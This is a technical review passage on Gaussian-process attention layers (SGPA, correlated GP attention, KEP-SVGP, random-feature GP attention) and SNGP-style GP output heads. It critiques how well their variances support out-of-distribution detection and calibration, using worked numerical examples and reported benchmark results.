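The query at 2 lies exactly on the global key, yet its variance is eleven times that of the query at 0, the farthest of the four from the key. The queries at 1 and 3 are equally far from the key, but their variances differ by a factof about 3,000. A short query has a low prior variance, and the posterior variance of a GP can't exceed the prior variance, so a short query always gets a low variance, however unfamiliar it is.

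The last column shows a possible fix, which is to divide the posterior variance by the prior variance. This cancels the effect of length and leaves only the dependence on distance. However, the sampling step uses the undivided variance, so the noise that reaches the classifier still depends on length. Whether this hurts detection depends on how the lengths of familiar and unfamiliar queries compare. The exponential kernel would help if a text model gave unfamiliar words longer query vectors, but the training objective doesn't ensure this.

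### Limits that Chen and Li state

Chen and Li concede in an appendix that the posterior mean may be unreliable for inputs far from the training data. The worked example shows why this can happen. The network computes the keys and values of an unfamiliar sequence with weights it learned on familiar ones, and the mean need not return to zero far from the global keys. The method then depends on the variance being large enough to reduce confidence in a prediction when the mean could otherwise produce a confident error.

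They also say it is unclear what kind of similarity a deep kernel measures. In the fifth layer, the kernel compares vectors that four layers of attention and feed-forward networks have already transformed. Two queries that are close together there may come from very different images, and the distance between them has no obvious meaning in terms of the original pixels or words. The earlier layers could even map unlike inputs to nearly the same features (feature collapse), and then no kernel in the later layers could tell them apart.

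### Running costs

In Chen and Li's CIFAR-10 experiments, SGPA took about 139 seconds per training epoch, compared with about 31 seconds for an ordinary transformer. Prediction also takes more computation because the model must process each input several times.

Memory is a harder limit. Mahfoozi and colleagues tested a single attention layer with four heads on sequences of increasing length, in batches of 16, using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. SGPA ran out of memory beyond 1,024 tokens, while ordinary attention still ran at 4,096. Both need an $L\times L$ matrix for every head and every sequence, which takes only about 1 GB at 2,048 tokens. But in SGPA each of a head's 32 output coordinates can have its own $S_G$ and so its own covariance matrix. Storing all of these in full would take about 9 GB at 1,024 tokens and 34 GB at 2,048, which would explain why SGPA failed beyond 1,024.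 An implementation that kept only each token's variance would need far less memory but would ignore the correlations between tokens.

The greatest practical obstacle is that SGPA cannot use existing pretrained transformers. These models use separate projections for queries and keys and a softmax that makes the attention weights sum to one, and SGPA changes both. Getting the variance therefore requires training a transformer from scratch, with several times the usual computation per epoch.

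## Asymmetric and faster versions of Gaussian process attention

SGPA uses the same projection for queries and keys, and its computation still grows quadratically with sequence length. Three later designs address these limitations. Correlated GP attention lets the two projections differ, kernel-eigen pair attention does the same with much less computation, and random-feature attention reduces the growth in computation to linear. For OOD detection, it matters more which data lower the variance. SGPA uses global keys that are fixed after training and shared by all inputs, while several of the later designs use the other tokens of the input being tested.

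### Two projections of one latent function

Bui, Huu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation*, derive a query function and a key function from a single latent GP $f$, which has a squared-exponential kernel $k$ with length-scale 1. For a token $x$, written as a row vector, and up to a learned scale for each function,

$$z_q(x)=f(xW_Q),\qquad z_k(x)=f(xW_K).$$

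The covariance of $z_q(x)$ with $z_k(x')$ is $k(xW_Q,\,x'W_K)$. The kernel is symmetric, but swapping the two tokens changes the covariance. Suppose tokens are numbers, $W_Q=1$ and $W_K=2$. A token at 1 then has its query at 1 and its key at 2, while a token at 2 has its query at 2 and its key at 4. The second token's query coincides with the first token's key, so their kernel value is 1. The first token's query is 3 away from the second token's key, so their kernel value is only 0.01. The second token therefore attends much more strongly to the first than the first does to the second.

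To predict the query function from the key function, the layer goes through the latent function's values at a set of points $O$. It estimates those values from noisy observations $z$ of the key function, then estimates the query function from them. The resulting mean is

$$m=\mathcal{K}_{QO}(\mathcal{K}_{OO}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{OK}(\mathcal{K}_{KK}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}z .$$

Instead of using data in the usual sense, Bui and colleagues set the observations to $z=(\mathcal{K}_{KK}+\sigma^2I)v$, where $v$ is a column of the value matrix, so that the last inverse cancels. This leaves kernel attention with the attention matrix $\mathcal{K}_{QO}(\mathcal{K}_{OO}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{OK}$.

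The attention weight compares a query and a key through the latent points. If a query, a key and the only latent point coincide, the weight is $1/1.1=0.91$ with a noise variance of 0.1. If the latent point is 3 away, the weight drops to 0.0001, even though the query and key still coincide. In their experiments, Bui and colleagues obtain the latent points by linearly projecting the input's own tokens.

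The relays look more like an approximation than a requirement. Bui and colleagues say they introduce these latent points because the query and key functions are not jointly Gaussian. But both functions are values of the same GP at different points, so they are jointly Gaussian by definition. With the same choice of $z$, the ordinary GP mean is $\mathcal{K}_{QK}v$, which is plain asymmetric kernel attention.

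With $B=\mathcal{K}_{QO}(\mathcal{K}_{OO}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$, the covariance that goes with the two-step mean is

$$\Sigma=\bigl[\mathcal{K}_{QQ}-B\,\mathcal{K}_{OQ}\bigr]+B\bigl[\mathcal{K}_{OO}-\mathcal{K}_{OK}(\mathcal{K}_{KK}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{KO}\bigr]B^{\top}.$$

The first bracket is the uncertainty about the query function that would remain if the latent values were known. The second is the uncertainty about the latent values given the keys. Suppose the only latent point is exactly at the query. If the only key is there too, the variance is 0.17. If the key is far away, the variance is 0.92, nearly all of it from the second bracket.

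### The uncertainty regulariser

The layer passes only its mean to the next layer. It does not sample, as SGPA does, so the variance does not reach the class probabilities at test time. Uncertainty enters through the training loss instead:

$$\text{loss}-\alpha\bigl[\log\mathbb{E}\,p(z_q=m\mid z_o)+\log\mathbb{E}\,p(z_k=z\mid z_o)\bigr],$$

where $z_o$ holds the latent values, the expectations are over the GP prior on them and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the regulariser. Bui and colleagues add it because they expect that training on classification alone can lead to brittle, high-variance predictions, especially on out-of-distribution data. Maximising the bracket, they argue, minimises the uncertainty of the attention output.

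The equations do not fully support this. The bracket replaces the expectation of a product with a product of expectations, which is valid only if the two functions are independent, but the design depends on their correlation. Averaging over the prior also removes most of the information about the variance given the latent values. The result is roughly the prior density of the layer's output, which favors small outputs over large ones.

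For training, Bui and colleagues replace each logarithm with a lower bound. For example, with one query, one latent point, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and an output of zero, the query half of that bound gives a penalty of 0 when the latent point is far from the query and the variance is 1. When the two points coincide, the variance falls to 0.09 and the penalty rises to 6.7, so the regulariser discourages low variance in this example. It may still improve calibration by restraining the outputs, but it does not ensure that familiar inputs have a lower variance than unfamiliar ones.

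### The sparse form of correlated attention

The exact layer inverts $L\times L$ matrices, which takes on the order of $L^3$ steps for $L$ tokens. The sparse version uses two sets of learned inducing points, $S$ for the step from latent values to queries and $T$ for the step from keys to latent values. Its mean is

$$m=\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathcal{K}_{QS}\Bigl(\mathcal{K}_{SS}+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathcal{K}_{SO}\mathcal{K}_{OS}\Bigr)^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{SO}\,\mathcal{K}_{OT}\Bigl(\mathcal{K}_{TT}+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathcal{K}_{TK}\mathcal{K}_{KT}\Bigr)^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{TK}\,z .$$

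Here $z$ is the column of values. According to Bui and colleagues, the computation takes on the order of $M^3+L^2M$ steps, where $M$ is the number of points in the larger set. The $L^2$ comes from building the full attention matrix. Multiplying the factors into the values from right to left would avoid building that matrix and take on the order of $LM^2$ steps for the mean. Memory is also a problem in practice. Mahfoozi and colleagues found that sparse correlated attention could handle only 512 tokens on a 24 GB graphics card, while SGPA could handle 1,024 on the same card.

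A more serious defect for OOD detection is that the sparse variance is lowest far from the inducing points, where the layer has the least information. The approximation assumes that only noise of variance $\sigma^2$ remains once the values at the inducing points are known. This leaves out the term $\mathcal{K}_{QQ}-\mathcal{K}_{QS}\mathcal{K}_{SS}^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{SQ}$, which in an ordinary sparse GP returns the variance to its prior value far from the inducing points. Suppose there is one inducing point in each set, one latent point and one key, all at 0, with a noise variance of 0.1. A query at 0 then gets a variance of 0.35, and a query at distance 3 gets 0.10. Restoring the missing term would correct this.

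### Singular vectors in place of inducing points

*Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduces KEP-SVGP, which keeps the asymmetric attention matrix and builds two symmetric matrices from it.

Let $A$ be an $L\times L$ attention matrix, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention of token $i$ to token $j$. An entry of $AA^{\top}$ is large when two tokens attend to the same tokens. An entry of $A^{\top}A$ is large when two tokens receive attention from the same tokens. For example, if the first of two tokens attends only to the second, and the second attends to nothing, then

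$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad AA^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{\top}A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first product records which token sends attention and the second which token receives it. Both are symmetric and positive semi-definite for any $A$, so each can serve as the covariance of a GP. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) likewise describes this symmetry as how KEP-SVGP avoids the restriction to symmetric kernels.

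The singular value decomposition $A=H_e\Lambda H_r^{\top}$ connects the two. The columns of $H_e$ and $H_r$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which measure how much each pair of vectors contributes to $A$. It follows that

$$(AA^{\top})H_e=H_e\Lambda^2,\qquad (A^{\top}A)H_r=H_r\Lambda^2 .$$

KEP-SVGP replaces a function's values at inducing points with the function's projections onto the top $s$ singular vectors. Under the prior, these projections are uncorrelated and have variances $\Lambda^2$. The sparse GP therefore only has to invert a diagonal matrix, which takes $s$ divisions instead of about $s^3$ steps.

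Computing the decomposition for each input would cancel the savings, so the network learns to approximate it. It rescales each query and key to unit length and multiplies them by learned matrices, which gives $s$ numbers $e(x)$ from the query and $s$ numbers $r(x)$ from the key. If the decomposition is exact, stacking the rows $e(x)$ and $r(x)$ gives $E=H_e\Lambda$ and $R=H_r\Lambda$, respectively. An added loss, the square of an expression that equals zero for the true singular vectors, pushes the matrices towards this solution. The expression is also zero if both learned matrices are zero, so a low loss does not show that the network has found the decomposition.

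For each output coordinate, the query branch has the mean and covariance

$$m_e=E\Lambda^{-1}\mu,\qquad \Sigma_e=E\Lambda^{-1}S_u\Lambda^{-1}E^{\top},$$

and the key branch has the same formulas with $R$ in place of $E$. Training learns $\mu$ and $S_u$, which the two branches share. As in SGPA, the training objective also penalises the distance between the approximate posterior and the prior.

The layer draws a sample from each branch and merges the two. Adding them keeps the total computation at order $Ls^2$. Concatenating them requires an additional $L\times 2L$ weight matrix, which raises the computation to order $L^2s$ and restricts the layer to sequences of a fixed length. Chen and colleagues add the samples for text and concatenate them for images, with $s$ set to 5 or 10. They also show that factoring that matrix would make the computation for concatenation linear in $L$.

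By default, KEP-SVGP replaces only the last attention layer, whereas SGPA replaces them all, which partly explains why KEP-SVGP is faster in deep models. The fairest comparison is on film reviews, where Chen and colleagues used single-layer transformers, so both methods replaced one layer. An epoch took 17 seconds with ordinary attention, 32 with KEP-SVGP and 1,662 with SGPA.

### The term KEP-SVGP leaves out

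The full sparse GP covariance for the query branch would be

$$\bigl[AA^{\top}-H_e\Lambda^2H_e^{\top}\bigr]+E\Lambda^{-1}S_u\Lambda^{-1}E^{\top}.$$

Chen and colleagues drop the bracketed term, the part of the prior covariance that the top $s$ singular vectors do not explain. This term is usually small because attention matrices are often close to low rank. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, the top five singular vectors accounted for more than 95% of the variance in the attention matrices of an ordinary two-layer transformer.

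For an OOD score, however, the bracket is the important part because it raises the variance of a token that the learned directions do not describe. Suppose a token has a prior variance of 1 and training has reduced the variance along every learned direction to 20% of its prior value.

| Share of the token's prior variance that the learned directions explain | Variance with the bracket | Variance in KEP-SVGP |
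|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

KEP-SVGP assigns zero variance to a token entirely outside the learned directions, so in this respect it ranks tokens in the wrong order. The low-rank evidence is inconclusive because it comes from sentences like those the model was trained on. The learned matrices are the same for every input, and nothing makes them match the singular vectors of an unfamiliar input's attention matrix.

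Chen and colleagues instead attribute their method's performance on unfamiliar data to its features. They suggest that the low rank filters out noisy patterns and that informative features help separate OOD data from familiar data. Filtering probably helps a model classify a corrupted photograph, but it can also remove the evidence that an input is unusual.

### Random features and linear time

Random-feature GP attention (RFF-GPA), the method of Mahfoozi and colleagues, treats the keys as training inputs, the values as noisy observations and the queries as test inputs. Its mean is the standard GP mean,

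$$m=\mathcal{K}_{QK}(\mathcal{K}_{KK}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}v .$$

The formula keeps the inverse, so repeated tokens do not inflate the output as they do in kernel attention. With a noise variance of 0.1, the mean for a hundred identical patches of sky is 0.999 times the value of one patch.

Random Fourier features replace the kernel matrix $\mathcal{K}_{KK}$ with $\Phi_K\Phi_K^{\top}$, where $\Phi_K$ has one row of $M$ features for each key. The Woodbury identity then gives

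$$(\Phi_K\Phi_K^{\top}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}I-\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\Phi_K\Bigl(I+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi_K^{\top}\Phi_K\Bigr)^{-1}\Phi_K^{\top}.$$

Only an $M\times M$ matrix now needs inverting. After some simplification, the mean and the variance for a query with features $\phi_q$ become

$$m_q=\phi_q^{\top}(\Phi_K^{\top}\Phi_K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\Phi_K^{\top}v,\qquad \sigma^2\,\phi_q^{\top}(\Phi_K^{\top}\Phi_K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\phi_q .$$

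In this form, the layer fits a new small Bayesian linear regression from key features to values for each input, then uses it to make predictions at the queries. The largest step is forming $\Phi_K^{\top}\Phi_K$, which takes on the order of $LM^2$ operations. With $M = 64$ features, this is 16 times fewer than $L^3$ at 256 tokens and 4,096 times fewer at 4,096 tokens.

Each head of the layer works as follows during training:

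1. Compute the queries, keys and values from the tokens.
2. Draw random frequencies from a Gaussian with a learned mean and a learned diagonal covariance.
3. Turn the queries and keys into cosine and sine features at those frequencies.
4. Compute the mean and variance of the output for each token.
5. Draw an output for each token by adding independent noise with that variance to the mean, and pass it on.
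6. Update the weights, the noise level and the frequency distribution to make the correct labels more probable.

The learned frequency distribution determines the kernel. A larger covariance means a shorter length-scale, and a non-zero mean multiplies the kernel by a cosine, which makes tokens at certain distances negatively correlated. Mahfoozi and colleagues tried a separate, more flexible posterior for the frequencies. This posterior tended to collapse back to the prior and made training less stable, so they use the prior instead.

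The objective they derive therefore has no penalty for departing from a prior, unlike SGPA's. When the features determine the answer well, the variance is proportional to the learned noise level $\sigma^2$. Sampling noise usually makes the training labels less probable, so the objective favors reducing $\sigma^2$ and does little to keep it high. As in SGPA, the variance may then reflect how much noise the network tolerates more than how familiar the input is.

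RFF-GPA again uses one projection for queries and keys. The correlated variant, RFF-CGP, applies the same features to the two-step mean of Bui and colleagues:

$$m=\Phi_Q\Phi_O^{\top}(\Phi_O\Phi_O^{\top}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\Phi_O\Phi_K^{\top}(\Phi_K\Phi_K^{\top}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}v .$$

Two applications of the Woodbury identity keep this linear in $L$. For the variance, Mahfoozi and colleagues use only the first bracket of the correlated covariance, which is the uncertainty that remains once the latent values are known. This omits the uncertainty about the latent values given the keys. They argue that the terms containing the data cancel, which is true of the terms containing the values but not of the omitted uncertainty. In the earlier example with the latent point at the query, the short formula gives a variance of 0.09 wherever the key is, while the full formula gives 0.17 for a nearby key and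 0.92 for a distant one.

### Which data lower the variance

In a GP trained on a dataset, low variance at an input means the training set contained similar examples. In exact GP attention and RFF-GPA, the "training inputs" in the formula are the keys of the input being tested. The real training data affect the variance only through the learned weights. The following argument is based on reading the equations, not on an experimental result.

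When queries and keys coincide, the exact covariance simplifies to

$$\Sigma=\mathcal{K}-\mathcal{K}(\mathcal{K}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathcal{K}=\sigma^2\,\mathcal{K}(\mathcal{K}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}.$$

With a squared-exponential kernel and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance of each token is then:

| Tokens in the input | Variance of each token |
|---|---|
| Two very different tokens | 0.091 |
| Two identical tokens | 0.048 |
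| 64 identical tokens | 0.0016 |

For $n$ identical tokens, each token's variance is $0.1/(n+0.1)$. Because each token counts as an observation of itself, no token's variance can exceed 0.091, even though an unfamiliar input should approach the prior value of 1. The variances instead measure how much the tokens in an input differ from one another. Their sum divided by $\sigma^2$ gives an effective number of distinct tokens, which is about 1 for 64 identical tokens and 58 for 64 very different ones.

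This is a poor guide to whether an input is familiar. With CIFAR-10 images cut into 64 tokens of four by four pixels, a blank image, which belongs to none of the ten classes, could get a variance nearly sixty times lower than a detailed photograph from a familiar class, such as dogs. Among real images, those with large plain areas would tend to get low variances and busy ones high variances, whatever their class.

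Position embeddings reduce this effect. The network adds these learned vectors to each token to mark its place in the image, so identical patches in different places have different keys. If the embeddings lower the kernel value between any two patches of the blank image from 1 to 0.9, the variance rises from 0.0016 to 0.051. At a kernel value of 0.5, it is 0.084. The blank image still has a lower variance than an image whose tokens are all very different, but the gap can become small, depending on the learned weights.

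Using separate projections for queries and keys would remove the ceiling of 0.091, because a query could then lie far from every key, including the key of its own token. But the variance would still measure distance from the keys of the same input.

Random features further lower the limit on the average variance, because with $M$ features the effective number of distinct tokens cannot exceed $M$. Mahfoozi and colleagues used 64 features for the 256 patches of a CIFAR-10 image, so at a noise variance of 0.1 the average variance over the patches cannot exceed 0.025, even if the patches have nothing in common.

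Mahfoozi and colleagues tested whether the variance responds to local changes. They added noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a photograph of a bird, first on the bird and then in the background. In both cases, the variance rose mainly around the altered patches, while the prediction remained "bird". The variance may have risen because the noisy patches were unlike the training data, or because they were unlike the rest of the photograph. An image made up entirely of one unfamiliar texture would distinguish these explanations, because its variance should be high only if the first is correct.

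The learned weights could in principle correct this problem. Training might map familiar tokens close together and leave unfamiliar ones scattered, so that varied keys would indicate an unfamiliar input. However, the training objective does not require this, and keeping different familiar tokens apart can also help with classification.

Correlated GP attention depends on the input in the same way, because its latent points and keys both come from the input's own tokens. If the latent points coincide with the queries and keys, 64 identical tokens get a variance of about 0.003.

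SGPA measures distance from its global keys instead, so the other tokens in the input do not change a token's variance. If a blank image's 64 tokens all lie far from every global key, they all keep a variance near the prior value. *Probabilistic Attention based on Gaussian Processes for Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) applies the same principle to data where each label belongs to a whole group of items. Its inducing points must represent the training distribution, and training optimises their locations.

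KEP-SVGP also avoids the problem of repeated tokens. A token's variance depends only on its own $e(x)$ and $r(x)$ and on parameters fixed by training, so each of 64 copies gets the same variance as a single token. Training data thus influence the variance more directly than in RFF-GPA. But KEP-SVGP leaves out the bracketed term, so a token far from the learned directions gets a low variance instead of a high one.

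As in an ordinary GP, none of these variances depends on the values. In exact GP attention, two tokens with the same key get a variance of 0.048 whether their values agree or are 5 and −5. The variance can show that the tokens share a key, but not that their values conflict.

The table compares the designs. $L$ is the number of tokens, $M$ is the number of inducing points, global keys or random features, and $s$ is the number of singular vectors.

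| Design | Kernel | What the variance depends on, besides learned kernel settings | Order of computation | What the layer passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP attention | Symmetric | The input's own tokens | $L^3$ | Mean, with a variance available |
| SGPA with global keys | Symmetric | Distance from global keys fixed in training | $L^2M+M^3$ | Random sample |
| Correlated GP attention | Asymmetric, through a latent GP | The input's own keys and latent points | $L^3$ | Mean |
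| Sparse correlated GP attention | Asymmetric, through a latent GP | Learned inducing points and the input's own tokens; lowest far from the inducing points | $L^2M+M^3$ | Mean |
| KEP-SVGP | Two symmetric products of an asymmetric matrix | Directions fixed in training; zero outside them | $Ls^2$ (added) or $L^2s$ (joined) | Random sample |
| RFF-GPA | Symmetric, from random features | The input's own keys | $LM^2$ | Random sample |
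| RFF-CGP | Asymmetric, from random features | Latent points, but not the keys | $LM^2$ | Random sample |

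## A Gaussian process as the final layer

The attention designs change how a transformer compares its tokens, so adopting one usually means retraining the whole network. A Gaussian process head replaces only the last layer, which turns the network's final feature vector into logits. The head compares that vector with the feature vectors of training examples.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used version, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). The Liu and colleagues who proposed the energy score are a different group. SNGP combines a GP head with spectral normalization, which limits the weights of the earlier layers and is meant to keep unlike inputs apart in feature space. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*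 (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) extended the method and tested it more widely.

### Fixed cosines and learned weights

Let $h(x)$ be the network's final feature vector for an input $x$. The head first turns it into $D$ random cosine features,

$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos\bigl(W h(x)+b\bigr).$$

Each row of $W$ is a random frequency drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each entry of $b$ is a random phase between 0 and $2\pi$. The method samples both once, before training, and never changes them. As with the cosine and sine pairs described earlier, the dot product $\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x')$ approximates the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1. Both papers use 1,024 features, so the approximate kernel value of two very distant inputs is zero give or take about 0.03, which is $1/\sqrt{1024}$.

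The logit for class $k$ is $f_k(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}\beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ is a vector of learned weights. Gradient descent fits these weights together with the rest of the network, using the usual classification loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac12\lVert\beta_k\rVert^2$ that comes from the Gaussian prior. So far, the head is an ordinary two-layer network with a frozen first layer.

### The covariance from one pass over the data

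The variance comes from a Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss pins the weights down and leaves little uncertainty. During the last training epoch, SNGP adds up the curvature over all training examples:

$$\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top},$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ for example $i$. It then inverts this matrix once. For a new input, the variance of the logit is

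$$v_k(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma_k\,\phi(x).$$

If $\phi(x)$ points in a direction that no training example shares, the sum contributes nothing and the variance is about 1, the prior value. Training examples with similar features reduce the variance.

The factor $p(1-p)$ gives an example more weight in this variance when the model is unsure of its label, whereas the exact GP described at the start of the report weights every observation equally. Suppose that a two-class model has a single logit and that 5,000 training examples, as many as CIFAR-10 has per class, share one feature vector.

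| Probability of the correct label | Weight of each example | Variance at the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0008 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.17 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.67 |

The better the network fits its training data, the less those data reduce the variance. Modern networks often fit their training sets almost perfectly, so familiar inputs could have nearly as much variance as unfamiliar ones. The prior's penalty limits this effect. At full strength, it makes the best logit for this cluster 6.6, which gives a probability of 0.9987 and a variance of 0.13, still well below 1. If the training recipe weakens the penalty, the gap between the variances of familiar and unfamiliar inputs shrinks.

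Liu, Lin and colleagues justify the Laplace approximation by noting that it becomes exact as the amount of data grows, because the model has finitely many weights. But Li and colleagues' objection applies when there is that much data, because enough varied data determine all 1,024 weights and the variance disappears everywhere. SNGP probably avoids this in practice because a trained classifier gathers its training data into a few clusters, which occupy only a few of the 1,024 directions.

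### From variance to confidence

To get class probabilities, the head has to average the softmax over the Gaussian distribution of the logits. This average has no closed form. The head can sample the logits, which is cheap because only the last layer is random, or it can use the mean-field approximation:

$$p(y=k\mid x)\approx\mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right).$$

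Liu, Padhy and colleagues found that the two perform similarly. The formula resembles temperature scaling, except that each input has its own temperature. The table gives the resulting confidence for a two-class model.

| Mean logit | Variance 0 | Variance 1 | Variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the unit-scale kernel of the 2020 paper, the variance can hardly exceed 1, so the denominator is at most 1.18 and the correction reduces a logit by no more than 15%. Lowering the confidence for a logit of 4 to 0.6 through the variance alone would take a variance of about 245. SNGP can therefore assign low confidence to out-of-distribution inputs only if the mean falls too.

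The 2022 version adds an amplitude that multiplies the kernel, allowing larger variances. Liu, Padhy and colleagues recommend fitting it on held-out data from the training distribution. This can calibrate the model on familiar inputs, but the procedure doesn't check the value on OOD inputs. They also report that the amplitude hardly affects OOD detection, and suggest the reason is that multiplying every uncertainty by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. Scaling does preserve the ranking by variance, but it can change the ranking by corrected confidence. For example, an input with mean 4 and variance 1 has higher confidence than one with mean 3 and variance 0.1, but multiplying both variances by 100 reverses the order. The amplitude may have had little effect in their experiments because the mean largely determined the ranking.

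The choice of OOD score supports this reading. The 2020 paper uses the Dempster–Shafer metric, $K/(K+\sum_k e^{f_k})$ for $K$ classes, which increases with the energy and so ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does. For a ten-class SNGP trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD set, Liu, Padhy and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.984 with this score and 0.960 with the top probability. The energy is −2.3 if all ten logits are zero, and about −10 if one logit is 10 and the rest are zero. A fall in the mean logits can therefore raise the energy without any change in the variance.

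### Whether the mean falls far from the data

In an exact GP, the mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, which approach zero with distance from the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues conclude from this that SNGP's logits approach zero far from the data. With finitely many random features, this is only approximately true. The cosines in $\phi(x)$ do not decay with distance, so the vector has a length of about 1 everywhere. Far from the data, their phases are effectively random, and the logit behaves like a random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert\beta\rVert/\sqrt D$.

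For inputs far from the training data, the logit's typical distance from zero depends on how hard the training problem was. Suppose there are two classes, each a single tight cluster, with logits of 4 and −4 on familiar inputs. If the clusters are many length-scales apart, the smallest suitable weight vector has a length of 5.7, and with 1,024 features a far input's logit is typically about 0.18 from zero, which is harmless. If the clusters are only 0.14 length-scales apart, the function has to change steeply between them, so the weight vector needs a length of 57. Far logits are then typically about 1.8 from zero, for a confidence of around 0.85. Multiplying the number of features by four halves these distances.

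In a one-dimensional regression test, Liu, Padhy and colleagues compared the random-feature GP with an exact one. The two matched closely, apart from periodic ripples in the random-feature version. In preliminary experiments on the full method, more accurate random features did not meaningfully improve the results. The ripples therefore seem to be a minor problem in their settings, but the comparison provides little evidence about networks that place different classes very close together.

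### The argument for distance awareness

Both SNGP papers derive the design from the general claim that a model needs distance awareness to estimate its uncertainty well. They argue for this claim by treating prediction as a game against nature.

1. The inputs a deployed model meets come partly from the training domain and partly from outside it. Training reveals how labels behave inside the domain and nothing about how they behave outside.
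2. A proper scoring rule, such as negative log-likelihood, measures the quality of the predicted probabilities. Calibration error will not do, because a model can reach zero by ignoring the input and always predicting the overall class frequencies.
3. Since labels outside the domain could follow any pattern, a cautious model minimises its worst-case loss.
4. Outside the domain, the uniform distribution achieves this. If a two-class model predicts 0.9 and 0.1, nature can pick the second class, at a cost of 2.30. A prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 costs 0.69 whatever nature picks.
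5. The best overall prediction is therefore a mixture of the learned prediction and the uniform one, weighted by the probability that the input lies in the domain. With ten classes, a learned confidence of 0.98 and an even chance of being in the domain, the top class should get 0.54.
6. The model must therefore be able to estimate that probability, which requires a sense of the input's distance from the training data.

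Steps 1 to 5 follow from their assumptions, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues prove the uniform result for a broad family of scoring rules. A footnote in their paper states two of the assumptions, that nature is adversarial and that the classes are distinct in meaning. They give the counterexample of a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes include trucks. "Truck" is a sensible answer, and a uniform prediction would discard useful information. The argument is thus weakest for near-OOD inputs, which are also the hardest to detect.

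The proof stops at step 6. The mixture requires the probability that an input is in the domain, and distance is only one way to estimate it. A density model of the features or a separate classifier trained to recognise out-of-domain inputs could also be used.

The formal definition of distance awareness also has a problem, because it excludes GPs, which both papers present as the classic distance-aware model. The 2020 paper calls a model distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the average squared distance between the input and the training data. Suppose half the training data lie at −5 on a line and half at 5. The average squared distance is 25 at the empty midpoint, 50 at either cluster and 425 at the remote point 20. By this measure, the midpoint is closer to the training data than either cluster is. A GP with length-scale 1 has a high variance at the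 midpoint, a low one at the clusters and a high one at 20, so it does not meet the definition. The 2022 paper drops the square, but then every point from −5 to 5 has the same average distance. GP variance more closely tracks the distance to the nearest training examples, which is more useful for OOD detection. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) nevertheless adopts the squared version and proves that a density-based method satisfies it under certain conditions.

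Even a model that follows the mixture perfectly may be a mediocre detector if the user looks only at its class probabilities, because ambiguous inputs and out-of-distribution ones can both produce nearly uniform probabilities. Liu, Padhy and colleagues accept both distance from the decision boundary and distance from the training data as legitimate measures of uncertainty, and point out that SNGP's probabilities combine them. To separate ambiguous inputs from out-of-distribution ones, a user would have to look at the variance on its own.

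An ordinary last layer can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. Its logits are dot products between the feature vector and fixed weights, so they measure distance from the decision boundary. Without a bias term, doubling a feature vector that has a logit of 4 raises the logit to 8 and the confidence from 0.98 to 0.9997.

### What the head adds in practice

Liu, Padhy and colleagues also tested networks with the GP head but without spectral normalization, which isolates the head's contribution. The image classifiers are Wide ResNets, a type of convolutional network, and the score is the top probability. In the last row, a small convolutional network trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria must detect sequences from 60 classes discovered later.

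| Training data | OOD data | AUROC, ordinary last layer | AUROC, GP head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.946 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.799 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.797 |
| Known bacteria | Later bacteria | 0.640 | 0.654 |

The head improves detection most for images of house numbers, which are far OOD, and adds little for near-OOD images. Its effect on calibration is larger. Calibration error fell from 0.028 to 0.017 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.107 to 0.034 on CIFAR-100, with almost no change in accuracy. On ImageNet, it fell from 0.032 to 0.017.

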